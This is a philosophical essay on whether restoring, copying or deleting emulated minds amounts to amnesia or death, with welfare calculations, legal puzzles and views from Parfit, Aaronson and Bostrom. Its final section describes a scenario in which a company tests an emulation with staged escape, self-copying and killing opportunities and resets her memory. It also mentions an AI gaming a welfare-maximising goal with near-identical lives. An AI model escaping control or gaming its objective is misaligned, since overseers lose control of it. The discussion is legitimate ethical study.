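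For people who think that psychological continuity is enough for survival, restoring a recent backup is better described as amnesia than as death. That description becomes less informative as the backup gets older. A woman about to lose everything since the age of five would have amnesia in a sense, but she would also lose nearly everything she cares about, and being told that she will survive would be little comfort.

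### Hanson's forgotten party

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society in which emulations deliberately create copies that end after a short task. An emulation who has to queue at a government office splits off a copy to stand in line. The copy ends once the job is done, and the original carries on with no memory of queueing. The result has the same structure as restoring a mind from an old backup, because one branch ends and someone who shares its past but not its latest experiences continues.

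Hanson compares a short-lived copy of an emulation to a person who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing that he won't remember the evening. Towards the end, he could tell himself that he became a new creature when he took the drug, that tomorrow's man is someone else, and that he is about to die. Or he could think that he will be the same man tomorrow, with a gap in his memory. Hanson predicts that emulations will think the second way about their short-lived copies, because those who do will do better in a competitive economy, which will select for them. He doesn't claim that this view is philosophically correct.

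The copies' attitude is poor evidence about whether ending a copy is bad for it, because if employers only hire emulations whose copies don't mind ending, very few copies will mind, whatever the truth about death. Hanson's party example is better evidence, because his listeners were not selected this way, and presumably few of them would think the party-goer was dying.

But the party-goer still has the same brain, and an evening he can't recall can leave him fonder of a friend or warier of alcohol. When a copy ends, nothing from its hours in the queue carries over to the emulation who continues. The comparison also works best when the hours are uneventful. If the copy fell in love in the queue, or lost its religious faith, two hours might separate it from the original more than five quiet months separated the two Shriyas.

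In another of Hanson's examples, a president wants to invade a country for reasons he has to keep secret, and you don't know whether to trust him. You each make a copy, and both copies go into a sealed virtual safe, where the president's copy explains everything. Only a yes or no from your copy comes out. By then your copy may know something terrible about the war that you will never know. It might well want to go on living so it can tell people, which the arrangement has to prevent.

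Hanson also describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. In fact, every day a thousand versions of him each did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. If this happened every day of the year, about 7.3 million copies ended. On the branch reading, all of them died to keep one man in comfort. On the amnesia reading, a single plumber has worked for about 1,660 years that he has forgotten.

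Hanson calls this a life of leisure "subjectively", which is accurate if it means the life that the plumber remembers. But if forgotten experiences still count towards how well a life goes, as the amnesia reading assumes, he has had a life of almost continuous plumbing rather than leisure. This may be no tragedy if he enjoys the work.

Forgetting also annoys other people. A colleague who told the copy something important will find that the original has never heard it. Hanson proposes copying whole teams, who work together and then end or retire together. Shriya and Alaleh could similarly make their backups on the same day and go back to them together. Neither would then have to explain the summer to the other, but nobody would be left who remembered it.

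Schwitzgebel discusses Hanson's related suggestion that someone who can't decide whether to marry could create a thousand duplicates, give them plenty of time to think, and follow the majority's advice. The duplicates cease to exist when they have finished. They might feel despair, indifference, or relief that a tiresome job is over. Schwitzgebel wonders whether duplicates who are too casual about their own deaths fail to appreciate their own worth. Hanson could reply that a duplicate who sees itself as part of a longer life does appreciate its worth, but doesn't think that this life is ending. The question is then whether the duplicate is right, and the economy in Hanson's story creates no incentive to find out.

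### Putting numbers on the loss

The time-relative interest account, which discounts a future by how strongly someone is connected to it, can measure Shriya's loss without settling whether she died. Suppose that on the morning of the jump she has 40 good years ahead of her, and count her connection to them as 1. If she lands safely, her interest in her future is worth 40 units. If she crashes, the restored Shriya has 40 good years instead. The parachutist's interest in those years is 40*c*, where *c* is the strength of her connection to the restored Shriya. So the crash costs her

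**40 − 40*c* = 40 × (1 − *c*) units.**

The table applies this to the three backups and compares the results with the deprivation account, which doesn't discount. The connection strengths are invented.

| Last backup | Connection to the restored Shriya | Loss with the discount | Loss without it, if the restored Shriya is her | Loss without it, if she is someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five months ago | 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
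| Ten years ago | 0.6 | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| At age five | 0.05 | 38 | 0 | 40 |

These figures leave out practical inconveniences, such as repeating the knitting course, and what Alaleh loses. Even so, the last two columns are hard to believe. A loss of 0 is absurd if the backup restores a five-year-old, and a loss of 40 seems far too high if Shriya has missed only the summer. The discounted figures rise with the age of the backup, which probably matches most people's reactions.

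The undiscounted account has a stranger consequence if minds wear out. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience, so that an emulation has a career of perhaps a century before younger versions replace it. Suppose Shriya's mind can last a hundred years. At thirty-five she has 65 years left, but if she crashes and is restored as she was at twenty-five, she has 75. If she is the same person and all her years are good, the undiscounted account appears to imply that the crash benefits her. If the 75 years are discounted for a connection of 0.6, they are worth only 45 units to the woman who jumped, so she loses 20.

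The date on a backup is only a rough guide to the strength of the connection. If an operator ran Shriya at a hundred times normal speed, she would live through about 42 years between March and August, so a five-month-old backup would lack more of her life than the ten-year-old one would at normal speed. Damage to a backup could also weaken the connection, however recent the backup was. Schwitzgebel thinks small errors would be acceptable, because people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day.

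Losses this small might make Shriya's taste for parachuting reasonable. If one jump in a thousand is fatal, a human with 40 good years ahead of her loses an average of about 15 days of life per jump. With a recent backup and a connection of 0.95, Shriya loses about 18 hours. But she won't learn from her accidents. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that a restored mind might keep making the mistake that destroyed it. Unless Alaleh warns her, the Shriya who comes home in August will be as keen to jump and as careless with her straps as she was in March.

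McMahan might reject this calculation. He thinks that a person lasts only as long as enough of her brain does, and the crash destroyed the nearest thing Shriya had to a brain. If the restored Shriya isn't her, and if a person can have this kind of interest only in her own future, the connection is 0 and the loss is 40 however recent the backup. The smaller figures depend on using his discount without his view of what people are. The magazine Nautilus raises a related doubt about whether backups could make an AI immortal, since a program, like an equation, is not a concrete thing that exists in space or time. If Shriya was a concrete thing, a backup of her program may not have preserved her.

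Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, takes nearly the opposite view, which he credits to Parfit. He thinks new selves replace us all the time. If so, the Shriya who boarded the plane would have been replaced that afternoon even if she had landed safely. On this view, the crash is bad because the woman who replaces her is less like her than a replacement usually is, and lacks what she learned that summer.

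Likeness may not be all that matters, however. Schwitzgebel imagines two duplicates who split twenty years ago but have lived almost identical lives since. He suggests that the death of one might still be much like an ordinary human death, because her spouse loves her in particular and not just anyone similar. Restoring someone from an old backup could involve a similar loss. Suppose that Shriya hardly changed between twenty-five and thirty-five, but spent those years married to Alaleh. A backup made at twenty-five might match her almost perfectly in character and still be a stranger to her wife. A measure of connection based only on character would leave out most of what the couple had lost.

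### Promises, prizes and crimes

Lawyers could settle much of the aftermath without deciding whether Shriya died. Schwitzgebel assumes that the restored Shriya gets the original's possessions and that nobody else inherits them. If she is the same person, she already owns them, and if she isn't, the law could make her the heir. She would bear the debts in both cases, because she would either still owe them herself or inherit only what was left after creditors had claimed from the estate.

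Promises are more difficult. Suppose that in July Shriya promised to give some lectures in China. The restored Shriya has no memory of this and dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps go if the backup is five months old, maybe needn't if it is five years old, and presumably needn't if she is now a child. In English and American law, a contract that depends on someone's personal skill generally ends when that person dies, so the organisers couldn't hold Shriya's estate to it if she has died, but she is bound if she has amnesia instead. People sometimes have to keep promises they regret, but most can remember what they were thinking at the time, whereas the restored Shriya has lost whatever made her decide, between March and July, that she wanted to go.

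Schwitzgebel also asks whether Shriya should accept a Nobel prize for work she did after the backup. The Nobel Foundation doesn't knowingly choose dead people, although a winner who dies after the announcement keeps the prize. So the committee would have to decide whether she had died. If it chose her, she would have to study her own papers before giving the lecture.

The hardest question is whether to punish the restored Shriya for a crime she committed in July. Courts today don't accept amnesia as an excuse. Günther Podola, who shot a London detective in 1959, claimed he couldn't remember doing it. The jury didn't believe him, and the appeal judges held that even real amnesia would not have made him unfit to stand trial. If Shriya merely has amnesia, she seems to be in Podola's position. But if the branch that committed the crime has died, the police have arrested a different person who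 is closely related to the culprit.

John Locke would have sided with her. He thought that people own the actions their consciousness extends to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes his example of a severed little finger. If his consciousness went with the finger, the finger would be the self that has to admit to what the whole body did yesterday. The restored Shriya's consciousness doesn't extend to July. Locke accepted that courts punish people for drunken acts they can't remember, because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence. In Shriya's case, a court can tell by checking the date of the backup.

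A reader of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* argues that the restored Shriya must still be punished for crimes committed after the backup, because otherwise people could use backups to escape punishment. If Shriya doesn't mind whether she continues or is replaced by a restored self, she could make a backup, rob a bank and then destroy herself. The restored Shriya would be innocent of the robbery but would keep the money, because she inherits Shriya's possessions.

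The court could close part of this loophole without punishing an innocent person by taking back the money, as it would from an heir who didn't know her inheritance was stolen. If Shriya planned the robbery before the backup, the restored Shriya remembers planning it and is guilty of that, even if someone else carried it out. The reader's argument is strongest for crimes that Shriya thinks of after the backup and that leave nothing to give back, such as murder. But the threat of punishment works only if she cares what happens to the restored Shriya. If she believes that her branch will simply die, a prison sentence for somebody else won't deter her.

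The same reader suggests that if Shriya made many copies, a court could divide the punishment among them. Ten copies might each serve one year of a ten-year sentence. This would deter her if she divided her concern among the copies in the same way. But if none of the copies committed the crime, they would still serve ten undeserved years in total, though shared more evenly.

Crimes committed before the backup are simpler to judge. Sandberg wondered whether every copy descended from a person would be guilty of what that person did before the copying. A single restored Shriya who remembers committing a robbery in February, and may still approve of it, is no less responsible for it than she was in March.

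### Dying to go back to a happier state

In another of Schwitzgebel's variations, the restored Shriya later falls into a deep depression and ends her life, hoping that a third Shriya, restored from a backup made before the depression began, will find a happier way forward. He asks whether this is suicide.

If restoration is a kind of amnesia, it looks more like a drastic medical treatment. Doctors treat some severe depressions with electroconvulsive therapy, which can erase memories from the weeks or months around the treatment, and patients may reasonably think the benefit is worth that loss. If restoration instead ends the life of the branch that has lived since the backup, Shriya is killing herself and leaving her home and her partner to a more cheerful person who shares her past only up to the backup.

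The choice can be close even when she expects to recover. Suppose that she would have three more bad years, each worth minus one unit, followed by 37 good ones. Staying as she is would be worth

**37 − 3 = 34 units.**

If the third Shriya would have 40 good years and the connection to her is 0.95, going back is worth 38 units to the depressed Shriya, which is slightly better for her than waiting through three bad years for 37 good ones. If her last happy backup is ten years old and the connection is 0.6, going back is worth only 24 units, and she would do better to wait. If the third Shriya is someone else, in whom she has no interest of this kind, going back is worth nothing to her, and she would be giving up 37 good years to escape three bad ones. Depressed people also tend to underestimate their chances of recovery, so she is badly placed to estimate these numbers herself. Human beings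 have no earlier state to go back to, and nothing in the argument supports suicide for them.

A doctor could pause Shriya and save her exact state while looking for a treatment, so she wouldn't need to destroy anything. The doctor could also start the earlier backup in the meantime, but if the paused Shriya were then cured, there would be two Shriyas with a claim to the same house and partner.

Restoring the backup may not work for long either. The third Shriya would have the same temperament, and might return to the same job and the same arguments without remembering how they turned out. If the job and the arguments caused the depression, she could be ill again within a year. She would at least need a letter from the second Shriya explaining what went wrong, like the one Parfit had to write before he fell asleep.

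## Deleting one copy and deleting the last copy

Suppose a doctor cures the paused Shriya while her restored backup is still running, so there are two Shriyas, and then deletes one to save money. Her friends might feel that nobody has died, because a woman with Shriya's childhood and most of her character is still there, but the deleted woman would probably have disagreed.

Marta is an emulated architect with 40 good years ahead of her. At noon her operator saves a copy of her state while she carries on running. If the operator later deletes the running Marta, how much she loses depends a good deal on how long ago the copy was saved.

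### A copy that never ran

Suppose the operator never starts the copy and erases it the same evening. The file never gave rise to any experience, and Marta still has everything in it except perhaps what she has forgotten since lunch. She does lose some protection. If there was a 1% chance that she would need the file, and it would have saved almost all of her 40 years, she loses about 0.4 units on average. A new backup the next day would restore most of that protection.

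Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, imagines someone who makes backups of himself before a dangerous climb, comes home unharmed and finds the backups an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither. If nobody was ever going to run them, "neither" seems right, since the climber is alive and has lost only a precaution.

The answer is less clear for an old backup. A backup from twenty years ago may hold a memory of her grandmother's voice that Marta has since lost. Erasing that backup destroys a version of her that exists nowhere else, even if nobody planned to wake it.

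The case is also less clear if the operator had meant to start the copy in the morning and send it to work in another city. Erasing the file then prevents 40 years of good life, but it is hard to say who has lost them. Perhaps Marta has, because she had two futures at noon and now has one. Or perhaps a second person would have begun to exist in the morning, in which case Višak's point about uncreated mice applies and nobody has lost anything. Unlike an uncreated mouse, the file already contains a wish to go on living, but that wish was Marta's, and she is still alive.

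### One second after the split

Now suppose the operator starts the copy at noon, in a virtual room just like Marta's, and deletes it one second later. The copy has run long enough to become aware of about three doorbells. Nobody will remember that second of experience.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a being that splits into five, each with full memories of the time before the split. Ten minutes later, somebody kills one of the five. They think this is less of a tragedy than killing a single being who never split, and that the difference might affect who should take on dangerous jobs, especially if the beings can plan their splits in advance.

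Most people will probably agree with them, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. The memories that the second Marta loses are trivial, but she also seems to lose 40 years. It is tempting to reuse the calculation for Shriya's parachute accident, where the restored Shriya's 40 good years made up for most of what the crash took away. But the restored Shriya only got to live because of the crash. The first Marta would have had her 40 years anyway, so they don't compensate the second Marta for anything. Let *c* be the strength of the second Marta's connection to the first one's future. If the operator lets her run, she has a stake in two futures. If he deletes her, she has a stake in one. Her loss is

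**(40 + 40*c*) − 40*c* = 40 units,**

however close the two of them are.

To get a smaller figure, we need a different idea of what she wants. Perhaps she wants at least one Marta to have a good life, and a second such life would add little. Then only the better of her two prospects counts. It is worth 40 units before the deletion and 40*c* afterwards, so she loses

**40 × (1 − *c*) units,**

which is almost nothing one second after the split.

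Derek Parfit seems to have thought about division in this second way. Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that Parfit mentioned the doubled years of life as a reason to prefer division to ordinary survival. Yet Parfit concluded that division was only about as good as survival, or slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others. He never explained why twice as many years should matter so little. One explanation is that people want their lives to continue much more than they want to have several of them, and few of us regret having only one life at a time.

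### Ten years after the split

In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya being duplicated while she is still alive. Shriya-1 works as a scientist, and Shriya-2 stays at home with Shriya's newborn. Schwitzgebel thinks Shriya-2's death the day after the split would seem much less tragic than an ordinary human death, but would matter more and more as the two diverged.

Suppose Shriya-2 dies after ten years. She has brought up a child, and whatever she learned from this is in no backup and in no other mind. The previous section used an invented connection of 0.6 between a woman and her ten-year-old backup. Her connection to Shriya-1 should be weaker, because a backup stays as it was, whereas Shriya-1 has spent the ten years changing in her own direction. If each woman's connection to the Shriya who split is 0.6, a rough figure for their connection to each other is 0.6 × 0.6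 = 0.36. With 40 good years ahead of her, Shriya-2 then loses

**40 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 26 units,**

even if only the better of her two prospects counts.

That estimate may still be too low. If somebody told Shriya-2, shortly before deleting her, that the scientist would be fine, she might be glad, as she would be for a sister, but it would be odd if the news made her own prospects a third less bad. After ten years, it is natural to think that Shriya-1 is somebody else, in which case Shriya-2 loses all 40 units.

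### Aaronson's line between property damage and murder

Aaronson thinks that deleting an emulation is "at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because somebody can restore it from a backup, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder. He applies this rule however long the copies have been apart.

Both judgements follow from his opposition to irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts, perspectives or ideas, except possibly when their owner does it. He thinks the destruction is worse if the thing was valuable, took a long time to create or is hard to replace. For the same reason, he condemns genocide, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria.

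He considers it a great advantage that the principle doesn't mention anyone's experiences. A court would only have to decide whether society had lost a unique store of knowledge, not whether an emulation was conscious. If people disagreed about machine consciousness, the principle would still protect emulations from those who were sure that emulations felt nothing.

If emulations are conscious, though, the principle leaves out most of what matters. Killing a newborn baby is murder, even though the baby knows hardly anything and took only nine months to make.

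A copy that wants to live raises a similar problem for the principle. Suppose the second Marta has been running for an hour, in which she has watched the rain and thought of a better staircase for a library. She then learns that the operator is about to delete her, and she begs him not to. He tells her that the first Marta is well and offers to pass on her idea.

Aaronson could object that the operator is about to destroy something irreplaceable. The backup contains Marta as she was at noon, and the first Marta has spent the hour differently, so no other copy of her exists. But in that case every running copy soon becomes the last copy of what it has turned into. Destroying it gets gradually worse as it accumulates thoughts of its own, with no sharp line between property damage and murder.

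Even this gradual version is wrong to measure the harm by what the world loses. If the second Marta dictated every thought she had had since noon, the world would lose almost nothing by her deletion, but she would have just as much reason to beg not to be deleted. The exception for owners doesn't help her either unless she owns herself, because if the first Marta owns her copies, she may delete them whenever she likes.

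### Whether anyone could copy a brain

Aaronson suspects that biological people may never have spare copies. Nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, a result in quantum mechanics called the no-cloning theorem, and he conjectures that brains amplify tiny quantum events until they influence what a person does. If he is right, no scanner could learn enough about a living brain to predict its choices, or even to give reliable odds, without destroying it, and every human death would delete the last copy.

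He says he remains sceptical of this picture himself, and offers it as a conjecture that future experiments could refute. He also accepts that the brain's large-scale computation and information storage are almost certainly classical, meaning that they don't depend on delicate quantum states. So even if he is right, a scan might capture someone's memories and character without capturing whatever makes her choose tea over coffee on a particular morning. Those memories and that character could be enough for psychological continuity.

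### The branch-line case

The unwilling copy's situation resembles one that Parfit imagined for himself. A scanner records his body without destroying it, and a machine on Mars uses the record to make a Replica. Parfit, still on Earth, then learns that he will die of a heart attack within days. He can talk to the Replica, who has forty years to live. Parfit notes that if he pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing, so it seems clear that they are two different people. He called this the Branch-Line Case because his life has become a short branch off a line that continues without him.

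In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) imagines his Replica comforting him. The Replica will look after his children and write the book he has planned, and his friends may never know the difference. On his own theory, Parfit should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, but he admitted that he would find this hard to believe. He would find it much easier to think that soon nobody alive would be him, and that this was nearly as bad as an ordinary death.

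Parfit distinguished two kinds of concern about the future. One comes from caring about other things, such as finishing a book or protecting a child, and the Replica can do those things. The other is direct, like the dread of pain or death. Parfit thought ordinary survival involves nothing deeper than links such as memory and character. He concluded that this direct concern depends on a false belief, and that the dying man isn't missing anything people ordinarily have. Reminding himself of his arguments stunned his direct concern for a while, until he forgot them and the belief returned.

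If Parfit is right, the few days on Earth should not change much. Had the scanner destroyed him at once, the Replica would have given him what matters in survival. It would be strange if a few extra days of life made his situation nearly as bad as death. Those days are lost, like the half hour Parfit forgot after taking sleeping pills, but they are a small part of a life.

Someone who accepts this could tell the second Marta, an hour after the split, that deletion is about as good as going on living. If she objects that the first Marta won't feel what she feels, they can reply that her own future self doesn't feel it now either. But her future self, unlike the first Marta, will remember this conversation. That memory is only a weak connection after an hour, but after ten years she would have thousands of memories that the first Marta lacks, and Parfit's own reasons for reassuring her would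 mostly no longer apply.

### Persons as types and tokens

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks that both sides of the argument are partly right, because "the same person" can mean two things. He borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" occurs twenty times on a page, those occurrences are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet*, a token, has long been lost, but anyone can still read the play, which is the type.

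Walker thinks a person is likewise a type that can have several tokens. When the operator deletes the second Marta, he destroys a token, but the type survives in the first. In the Branch-Line Case, the man on Earth has a better claim to be Parfit than the Replica does, because he is the same token as before as well as the same type, while the Replica is only the same type.

Walker thinks the type usually matters more, and he supports this with a choice between two manuscripts of an unknown Shakespeare play. One is in Shakespeare's hand but lacks the last two pages, and the other is a complete copy by an assistant. It seems better to save the complete one. He then imagines that you are about to have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you can live. Most of the people he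 asked would rather the replica lived, and he argues that a purely selfish person could make the same choice.

He still thinks losing a token is a real loss, and that how bad the loss is can depend on the token's age. He would be more upset if somebody stole the copy of *Hamlet* he has owned since he was an undergraduate than if they stole one he bought yesterday. This fits the feeling that deleting a one-second-old copy of Marta is a small matter.

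The comparison with books weakens as the copies diverge. Walker recognises that a thousand replicas will have different experiences as soon as they leave the building, but his argument concerns the moment they wake. After ten years, the two Shriyas are more like two plays with the same first act than two printings of one play, so deleting either of them destroys the only token of its later type.

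Burning a copy of *Hamlet* harms only its owner or future readers, because a book has nothing to lose, but deleting the second Marta may also harm the deleted Marta herself. The survival of her type doesn't help her directly, because only tokens can enjoy anything.

### Whether duplicable minds deserve less

Some people conclude from cases like these that a copyable mind deserves less concern than a human one. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the Objection from Duplicability. On this view, human lives are fragile and unique, but a destroyed artificial mind can be replaced by another with the same memories, perhaps without the new mind knowing it is a replacement.

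They reply that engineers could make some artificial minds as fragile and unique as human beings. Such minds would deserve the same as we do, so being artificial can't in itself lower anybody's standing. This answers the general objection but doesn't cover Marta, who has copies. They accept that duplicability probably affects what we owe minds like hers, though not always downwards, since a mind that could live for a thousand years may have more to lose than we do. They are unsure how these considerations balance, but see no reason to hold all artificial lives in less esteem.

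The philosopher Christopher Grau has suggested that if engineers make minds that are easy to duplicate, they might also give them a weaker sense of where one self ends and another begins. It might then be acceptable to sacrifice one of these minds for another, even in ways that would horrify us if done to humans. That could be right for minds built from scratch. But an emulation of a human brain starts with a human sense of self, and Marta's copy begged for her own life, not for some version of Marta to survive.

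Treating every copy as a full person has awkward results too. In *Strange Intelligence*, a billionaire called Robo-Elon makes a million duplicates of himself just before an election. Even if each person could split only once a year, a population could double annually and grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Schwitzgebel calls beings that can split and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters" because they violate the assumption behind individual rights that individuals can be counted and stay separate.

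Merging a copy with the original would be kinder than deleting it. If the second Marta could rejoin the first and bring the memories of her hour with her, neither woman would have to lose anything she cared about. There would still be one fewer running mind, so anyone who measured deaths by counting minds would count the merger as a death.

### Whether two identical minds have twice the experience

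So far the two Martas have had slightly different experiences. But an operator could run two emulations from the same state, in identical virtual worlds, with no outside influence. On reliable computers, they would always think the same thoughts at the same moments. If the operator deleted one, it wouldn't be obvious that any experience had ended.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, names the two possible answers to how many experiences two brains in the same state have. According to Duplication, they have two experiences that are exactly alike. According to Unification, they have one experience, which both brains produce.

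Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, someone with a brain in severe pain could make an exact copy of it without adding any pain to the world. Torturing a person would be harmless if a copy of his tortured brain already existed somewhere. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes have almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it exists already. Under Unification, your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had been in, and stop again at 10:34.

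Unlike the argument about infinity, the argument about copying pain doesn't depend on cosmology. It is hard to believe that torturing someone is harmless because of events in another galaxy.

If there are two experiences, something must make one mind into two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire, running an emulation. An engineer slips a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, making two complete computers, and then pulls them apart. The insulation must be what turns one mind into two, since the halves already work separately before the engineer moves them. Without the insulation, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent the current through the lower half. With it, each half would keep working whatever happened to the other. Bostrom also argues that if the insulation leaks at random, the number of experiences can be a fraction.

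The physicist Kent argues that if we can describe one computer as several by imagining each wire divided, it is hard to say in general how many times anything is running. This gives some support to the idea that the number of computers doesn't matter. Bostrom would answer that real insulation makes two independent computers, but an imaginary division doesn't.

### A thousand lives for Alice

Kent uses a thought experiment to ask what repeating a life is worth. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and about to die of a disease that has spared their brains. A programmer has time to scan them and can then run either many different people's lives or Alice's life many times over. The emulations are sealed off, so they can't affect anyone outside or learn about each other. If a life has value *V*, then *N* lives are worth *NV* whether they belong to different people or are all Alice's, and repeating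 Alice's takes less work because it needs only one scan. But most people would surely rather save Bob and the others too.

He describes two views that would justify them. On the stronger one, replication futility, running Alice's life again adds nothing. On the weaker one, replication inferiority, it adds something, but less than running a new person's life. He finds it hard not to think that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He might be happy to hear that he would get an extra year of life as an emulation, but if many computers were going to run that same year, he would feel little, if any, gratitude for the repeats.

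Someone could hold the stronger view without accepting Unification by saying that Alice's second life contains a second set of real experiences, but that these have no value. But if a repeated happy life adds nothing good, a repeated life of agony presumably adds nothing bad. Very few people would accept that a programmer who has already run one such life makes things no worse by running it a billion times.

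So the preference for variety probably comes from a concern for fairness, not from how much experience there is. As Kent himself suggests, it seems unfair to give Alice all the lives and Bob none. Running Alice's happy year twice may produce twice as much happiness and still be a poor use of a computer that could have given Bob a year.

### What a deletion costs in total welfare

If we judge actions by the total welfare in everyone's lives, the harm of deleting a copy depends heavily on how much repetition counts. The table shows how many units of welfare disappear when an operator deletes one of two copies, each able to run for 40 good years. The middle column assumes, for illustration, that a repeat counts for half.

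| What the deleted copy would have done | Repeats count fully | Repeats count half | Repeats count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in storage for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated the other copy's life exactly | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Led a life of its own | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The second row could matter in practice. The Space Shuttle's main flight computers ran the same software in parallel and compared results, so that one faulty machine could not crash the spacecraft. A company might run three identical Martas for the same reason. Marta would not notice if the company shut down the two spares for good. If repeats count fully, three Martas produce three times as much welfare as one, and the shutdown would remove 80 units. If repeats count for nothing, it would only reduce reliability.

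The third row is more surprising. One second after the split, the second Marta has hardly any past of her own, but she was about to lead a different life from the first Marta's. Deleting her therefore loses 40 units of welfare, as much as the painless death of a human with equally good prospects. Her similarity to the first Marta doesn't reduce the loss, because this way of counting includes only the welfare she would have had in the future.

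But the world would also have lost 40 units if the operator had never started her. Anyone who thinks this figure fully measures how bad her death is must regard every decision not to make a happy copy as equally bad, and every idle computer as a disaster. Most people think that ending a life is worse than not beginning one. They can agree that the world loses 40 units either way, but add that only ending a life deprives someone of them.

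Giving repeats no value causes a further problem. Kent imagines that small faults briefly change the shade of a single point in one Alice's vision. If an exact repeat is worthless, this near-repeat can't be worth much more. An artificial intelligence told to create as many worthwhile lives as possible, but not identical ones, might therefore find the worthwhile life that takes the fewest resources to run, and run it everywhere with trivial variations. To prevent that, we would have to tell it how different two lives must be for both to count. Nobody has such a measure, and Kent worries that one might imply that the life of one worker ant adds little to the life of another, or even that some sets of human beings are worth less than others because they are too alike.

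### The last copy

Suppose now that a fire destroys the first Marta and all her backups, and the operator deletes the second Marta. An ordinary delete command often just marks the disk space as free, so somebody might recover her file until new data overwrites it. Once the operator has overwritten everything, nobody could reconstruct her even in principle, and she is dead in Ralph Merkle's information-theoretic sense.

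She need not have suffered, because the operator can stop her between two steps. Otherwise, her death has all the features of an ordinary one. Her experience has ended, and her simulated body has gone with the state that contained it, though if she had a robot body, it would remain as an empty machine. Her memories, character and attachments are gone, and no such individual exists any more. The two ways of calculating her loss, which gave very different results one second after the split, now both give 40 units, the value of the one future she had.

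Someone may delete the last copy without knowing it. Suppose that archives in Oslo and Lisbon hold the last two copies of a man, and a clerk at each archive erases its copy to save money, assuming that the other archive will keep its own. If the Oslo clerk does this on Monday and the Lisbon clerk on Tuesday, then by Aaronson's rule the Oslo clerk has damaged some property and the Lisbon clerk has killed someone, although both did the same thing for the same reason and the order made no difference to the man.

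Other people are the ones most clearly affected by whether a deleted copy is the last. If the first Marta had survived the fire, their brother would still have a sister who remembered sharing a bedroom with him, and a client could still get the library Marta had designed before the split. But how much less the second Marta herself would have lost depends on whether the two were still similar enough for one to live on in the other.

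Other people can lose a great deal even when a copy remains. If somebody deletes Shriya-2 after ten years, her daughter loses the mother who brought her up. The scientist from the laboratory remembers wanting a child, but she can't replace that mother.

Other people can also lose nothing when the last copy is deleted. Imagine an emulated hermit who lives happily on a computer that everyone has forgotten. She has no friends, and none of her ideas would have reached anyone. If a technician finds the machine and wipes it without looking, nobody will miss her, but she will still have lost the 40 good years she had left.

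## Why ending a mind can be wrong even if it is restored

Suppose a technician wipes the computer that runs an emulated hermit. The hermit loses everything. If he had instead paused her for a week and then restarted her, she might have lost nothing, but he would still have done it without asking her.

Suppose a doctor slips a sedative into her neighbour's tea and keeps him asleep for a week. She watches over him, and he wakes in perfect health. He had been coming down with flu and had no plans, so all he missed was a miserable week in bed. She may have done him a favour, but he has every reason to be furious, because the decision wasn't hers to make.

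A harm makes someone's life go worse, while a wrong violates what others owe them. The doctor wronged her neighbour without harming him, at least on balance. People can also harm each other without doing anything wrong, as when one applicant gets a job another badly needed.

### What a restart does not put right

An emulated man who doesn't age loses even less from a week's pause than the neighbour loses from a week's sleep, but he can make the same complaint if nobody asked him. But he can't reasonably expect the operator to ask about the constant tiny stops on a shared processor, because he accepts those when he agrees to share it, much as a hotel guest accepts that a cleaner will come into his room. That agreement wouldn't cover pausing him for a week so that somebody else could use the processor.

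A restart doesn't repair broken plans either. If the man had promised to speak at his daughter's wedding on Saturday and the operator pauses him from Thursday to Tuesday, he breaks his promise and can't warn her. Even if a storm postpones the wedding and he misses nothing, the operator has treated his plans as if they didn't matter. The operator has also risked the man's life, since something might have prevented the restart.

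The operator can do all this because he controls the hardware. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation needs computing time for everything she does. Chomanski adds that she is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit how the supplier may behave.

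Airline passengers also depend on other people for their survival, but they choose to, and only until the plane lands. Chomanski points out that an emulation can't agree to her dependence before she exists, and that it may last all her life. People who volunteer for a scan and survive it have made a choice of sorts, but they also have more reason to worry about being dependent. McKenzie and colleagues note that running on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests is a more alarming prospect if you think the emulation would be you.

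### The many Emmas

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation named Emma in 2080. OpenMind makes her by combining scans of thousands of volunteers, whereas the emulations discussed so far each model one brain. At first she is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustments, she can think as well as a human adult.

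OpenMind then has to make sure she is safe. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They also reset her to keep her productive. For office work, they prefer a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. Other copies exist only long enough to solve part of a problem and report the answer. By the time OpenMind releases her, the testing has taken about ten billion years of subjective time.

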